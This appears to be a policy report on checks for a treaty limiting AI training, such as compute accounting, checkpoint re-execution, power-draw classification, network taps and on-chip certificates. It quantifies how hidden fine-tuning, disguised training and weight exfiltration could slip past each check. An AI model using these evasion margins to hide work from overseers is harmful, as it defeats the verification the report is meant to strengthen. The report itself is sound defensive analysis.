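Suppose better methods reduce the error in the account to 5 per cent, slightly less than the 6 per cent that Dean and Larsen expect from strict audits. The reference cluster does about 1.3×10^27 FLOP a year, so a 5 per cent error is about 6×10^25 FLOP. That is around twenty times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and may be enough to train some of the Claude models released in 2026.

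| Error in the yearly account | FLOP it could hide | Runs at the draft's post-training cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6×10^25 | About 630 |
| 1% | 1.3×10^25 | About 126 |
| 0.1% | 1.3×10^24 | 12 |
| 0.01% | 1.3×10^23 | 1 |

Even a 0.1 per cent error could hide a training run large enough to be banned outright under the draft treaty, or nearly as much compute as was used in the published experiments behind all 36 of Barnett's innovations.

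As with the understated 35-day run, accounting for a shorter period makes undeclared work harder to hide. Separate accounts for small groups of chips help further. A run that takes 1,000 chips for three days is 1 per cent of the cluster's work in those days, but all the work those 1,000 chips did. Separate accounts need more meters, however, and Baker and colleagues warn that measuring every chip precisely may require changes to the servers' design. Separate accounts also wouldn't reveal a run that used only a small share of each chip's time.

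### Rerunning part of a declared job

A verifier can confirm that a declared training run took place by repeating a small part of it, which is called re-execution. The developer saves checkpoints during the run and gives the verifier a hash of each one, so that it can't replace the checkpoints later. The verifier then picks two consecutive checkpoints at random. The developer loads the earlier one onto a secure computer that both sides have inspected, along with the training code and the data for that stretch of the run. The computer repeats the training and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The verifier learns whether they match, but doesn't see the weights or the data.

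A match shows that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next. Somebody could still have constructed the record to pass the test, so Baker and colleagues add conditions that would be hard to fake. For example, the starting weights and the order of the data must be verifiably random, and each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data the model was just trained on, because models briefly memorise recent data. Researchers have done only limited experiments with these conditions. Some reinforcement learning can't meet the condition on data order because the model generates its own training data during training, which leaves a serious gap in checks on post-training.

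The verifier can't repeat everything. If it checks each segment of the work with probability s, and m segments are false, the chance that it catches at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^m

With s at 5 per cent, the verifier has a 40 per cent chance of catching a developer with ten false segments and a 95 per cent chance with sixty. Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every hour. A 35-day run has 840 segments, so the verifier would almost certainly catch a forbidden technique used throughout. A three-day run has 72 segments, so the chance is 98 per cent. A 42-minute fine-tuning run fits into one segment, so the chance is only 5 per cent. The same may be true of a forbidden dataset of a billion tokens in a run of 40 trillion, because the cluster processes a billion tokens in little more than a minute.

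The verifier would have to rerun 95 per cent of the work to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single false segment. Rerunning even 5 per cent of the reference cluster's work would take about 5,000 H100s, which would have cost around $160 million in 2025.

These checks would take less work if the segments were much smaller. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya points out that the number of checks a verifier needs doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. If 1 per cent of the recorded work is false, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding some of it. If 0.1 per cent is false, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance.

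By the same formula, a fine-tuning run at the cap, hidden in a year of the reference cluster's work, would take about 38,000 checks to find. If each check used eight chips for a minute, the total would be about 5,000 of the cluster's 876 million chip-hours. So finding a short run need not take too much computing, provided the verifier has a complete record of the cluster's work, in pieces small enough to repeat. Sampling the record can't find a run that was left out of it.

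### Rerunning inference

The verifier can also rerun inference by giving the declared model a random sample of the recorded prompts and comparing its answers with the recorded ones. This could expose a developer that declares an older, permitted model but runs a banned one. But the answers can differ slightly even if the developer is honest, because chips round numbers as they add them, which makes the result depend on the order of addition.

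One solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya argues that the verifier needs five facts for this: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the developer split the model across chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last one changes during normal operation, so the developer would have to log little more than one extra number. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, using software that isn't yet fast enough for routine checks.

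Another approach is to accept differences small enough for rounding to explain and flag larger ones. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* for a different problem, detecting a thief who smuggles a model's weights out of a company by hiding them in its answers. They tested it on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights and concluded that it offers strong protection at minimal extra cost.

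A treaty verifier would repeat such tests for years, so even rare false alarms would add up. A test with a 1 per cent false alarm rate has a 63 per cent chance of raising at least one in 100 uses. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that a verifier can apply after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit. The test quickly detected the cruder kind of manipulation on all four models in the study, but within 250 answers it missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token. That rate is slow for stealing a large model but fast enough for leaking a short secret.

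A developer could also prove mathematically that a model produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. These zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a shared secure computer, but they are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself normally takes about a second or less.

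### Recognising training from power draw

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a chip is running from measurements such as its power draw. Training is recognisable because the chip repeatedly runs data forwards through the model, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves data around, so it shows up as a short dip in power. Inference only runs data forwards.

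Chips already report their own power use, temperature and memory use about once a second. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded these readings in 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They also tried to disguise training in twenty ways, and accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent against the hardest unfamiliar workloads.

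The main problem for a treaty is that a dishonest owner could falsify these readings, because the owner's software passes them on. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future chips will protect the readings from tampering. Until then, their method suits a cloud provider watching its customers better than a verifier watching a developer that owns its chips.

A verifier can avoid this problem by clamping its own probe around the cable that powers the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with one H200, a newer version of the H100, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program identified training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it.

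Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of making training look like inference, and tested the program on each one after it had learned from the other three. It detected training at least 99 per cent of the time for three of the disguises. For the fourth, which mixes a light form of fine-tuning with a lot of inference, it succeeded only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip during weight updates raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which would matter for a long run, but a developer might not mind if a 42-minute run took two hours.

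### Checking that the work matches the declaration

A verifier that looks for anything that differs from the declared work doesn't need examples of every possible disguise. Scher and Thiergart suggested recording a chip's power draw while inspectors confirm that it is running an approved job, then checking later that the power draw still resembles the recording.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a small model of 168 million weights. The program learned only from recordings of permitted activity (inference and idling). Kimpson then hid 188 bursts of training inside ordinary inference, some only five seconds long. The program caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. The method could detect a training run that takes only part of a chip's time, which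 separate accounts for groups of chips would miss.

False alarms would be a problem on a full cluster. If each of the 100,000 chips in the reference cluster raised one every 8.8 hours, the verifier would get more than 11,000 an hour. The true rate could be much higher or lower, since the estimate rests on a single alarm. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms, because a training run on 1,000 chips should set off many at about the same time. It could also put probes on only a random sample of the chips. If it put them on 1 per cent, a run on 1,000 randomly placed chips would include about ten with probes.

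The method also depends on good recordings. If the verifier forgets to record one type of permitted work, the alarm goes off almost constantly whenever that work runs, so the mistake is usually obvious. It is worse if the developer secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, because the program may then treat training as normal and fail to raise the alarm. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, make them on several days, and later run known training to check that the alarm still works. A large developer would have far more types of permitted work to record than the three in this experiment.

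### One meter for the whole building

A meter on the building's power supply is much simpler to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at full power, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, with a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

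They then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked well, and in a small experiment with real training, using it took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. With the most effective version, 44 per cent of runs were detected within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. A run that lasts weeks would be hard to hide, but one that takes the whole cluster for an hour or two might go undetected.

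In the simulation, the main training run accounted for 90 per cent of the AI chips' peak power. Kimpson and colleagues divided the remaining 10 per cent equally among eight smaller training and fine-tuning runs, or 1.25 per cent each, and treated these as normal background. A fine-tuning run on 1 per cent of the reference cluster would be about the same size as one of these background runs, so the method was not designed to find it.

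### Limiting and tapping the network

Large training runs need fast connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a cluster into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and only slow ones between pods. The chips could still serve customers but could not easily combine for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if a treaty needs verification soon, because the technology exists and inspectors don't need to see any code.

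The limit would do more to slow a breach than to prevent one. A pod of 128 H100s does about 5×10^16 useful FLOP per second, so a run at the post-training cap would take 23 days instead of 42 minutes on the whole cluster, which would give the verifier more time to notice. But an experiment of 10^21 FLOP would still take only about five and a half hours, and removing a model's safeguards would take less than an hour. The limit would also be weaker against reinforcement learning, because chips that generate attempts need to exchange less data than chips that update weights.

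The verifier could install network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, to find out what the chips inside a pod are doing. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a server's connection would copy around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record only random samples. The next step would be to check that the captured data came only from the declared job, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

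Cankaya's design tries to avoid storing all this data with the verifier. It has five main steps:

1. A tap at the edge of each pod takes hashes of everything that goes in or out and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The developer keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce them, and a list of the jobs they belong to.
3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random, days or months later.
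4. The developer puts the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers inside its own building. At least three separate machines rerun the job, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
5. If the machines agree, they report whether the job was what the developer declared and whether it followed the rules.

This system could expose the San Francisco engineer's three-day job. The job was logged as an evaluation, but the saved copies of the weights would have passed through the taps. If the verifier chose the hashes of those copies, the developer would have to produce the copies themselves, and rerunning an evaluation would not reproduce them. If the developer had deleted the copies, it would also fail the check.

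The same design could include a test of a machine's memory. The verifier fills the memory with random numbers and then requests some of them back within a very short time. If the machine returns them correctly and on time, it has no room left for an undeclared model. Cankaya expects the test to take tens of minutes for a pod's main memory and hours for its solid-state drives, so a verifier could run it occasionally but not every night.

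### How ready is this system?

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For the reference cluster, those limits would be about $310 million and $31 million at 2025 prices. Nobody has built a complete system that could show whether these targets are realistic.

Some parts already exist, such as the network taps that stock exchanges and telephone companies use. Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices to capture and time-stamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange. Amodo Design, an engineering company that hosted the H200 in the two current-probe experiments, has compared kinds of taps and published early tests of wiping memory. But nobody has built the tamper-resistant filter that would stop a developer from hiding messages in ordinary network traffic. Cankaya doesn't know exactly what traffic enters and leaves a typical AI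 data centre, and the cost depends on this.

The draft asks readers to find its mistakes and calls its analysis of possible attacks underdeveloped. It assumes that a government and all its companies are cheating together, so a simpler version might be enough against a single developer hiding from its own government. For instance, inspectors with police powers could control who enters the building and question the staff who look after the taps.

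### Security features inside the chips

Chips could also keep records of the jobs they run. Many chips already have secure boot, which protects them from hackers by checking at startup that their basic software has an approved signature and blocking any software that doesn't. Baker and colleagues suggest approved software that would require the developer to state whether each job is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data are. The software would check this statement against what the job does and issue a signed certificate. The chip would count its certificates, so the developer could not omit one without detection.

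Chips could run at reduced capacity until the verifier confirms that it has received their latest certificates, which would give the developer a reason to hand over the certificates promptly.

Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually have the smallest margin of error of all the technical checks. But nobody yet knows how to write software that reliably recognises what a job is doing when the developer disguises it. The developer also has physical access to the chips and could tamper with them, so chips without strong enough protection might need replacing. Replacing every chip in the reference cluster would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices.

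A government might order its chip makers to build in a secret way around the controls, and checking the inside of a modern chip for this is extremely difficult. This is one of the biggest worries about this approach, but it matters less for a single-developer breach because a developer acting alone has no such help from the manufacturer. Its home government could therefore rely on the chips' own records more than a foreign government could.

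### Why permitted and banned work can look the same

The technical checks differ in which breaches they could reveal:

| Method | Prohibited fine-tuning | Hidden capability research | Banned internal deployment | Misreported training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Runs larger than the error | Large tests | Heavy undeclared use | Totals far below the truth |
| Re-execution | Runs declared as another job | Experiments declared as another job | A banned model declared as a permitted one | False data, code or methods |
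| Workload classification | Training declared as inference | Training declared as inference | Inference on chips declared idle | Training declared as inference |
| Taps and replay | Runs with traffic that no declared job explains | Experiments with traffic that no declared job explains | Forbidden requests to a model | False data, code or methods |
| Features inside chips | Any training job without approval | Any experiment without approval | Use of a model that isn't on the approved list | Missing or understated jobs |

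The last two rows describe systems that nobody has finished building. The others are limited because they measure physical activity, while a treaty often bans a purpose. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests uses the same program as fine-tuning it to answer them, but with different examples. In both cases, the chips do the same kind of arithmetic and draw about the same power.

Internal deployment is even harder to distinguish by its power draw. A banned model writing training code for staff and a permitted model writing code for customers are both doing inference, and if they have the same size and design, their power readings may be practically identical. Recomputing some of the answers would show which model produced them. If the model is permitted only for safety tests, the verifier also has to read the questions to check how it is being used.

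Small research experiments have the same problem, because even a verifier that knows exactly what ran may be unable to tell safety research from capability research. If a researcher works out a better training method on paper, a verifier has nothing to measure until somebody tests it.

Some permitted work can also look like training. Kimpson and colleagues note that large batches of inference may have a similar regular rhythm, and that a facility may have permission for some fine-tuning. In their experiment, the alarm also went off when a chip ran all the steps of training and then discarded the changes to the weights. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the developer for an explanation, and a verifier that treated every alarm as a violation would soon accuse an honest company.

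The verifier can narrow the problem by linking each measurement to a specific approval. It can then check whether 1,000 chips are running approved job number 412, with the declared starting weights, data and duration, rather than just whether they are training. If the engineer's employer had declared the three-day job as inference, a current probe might have exposed the false declaration within seconds. If it had obtained approval for safety fine-tuning and then used different data, the power draw would probably have looked normal, but re-execution could have revealed the switch if the verifier chose an affected segment. If the developer had declared the forbidden data but given it a harmless description, every measurement would have matched the declaration, and somebody would have had to read the data or test the finished model to find the breach.
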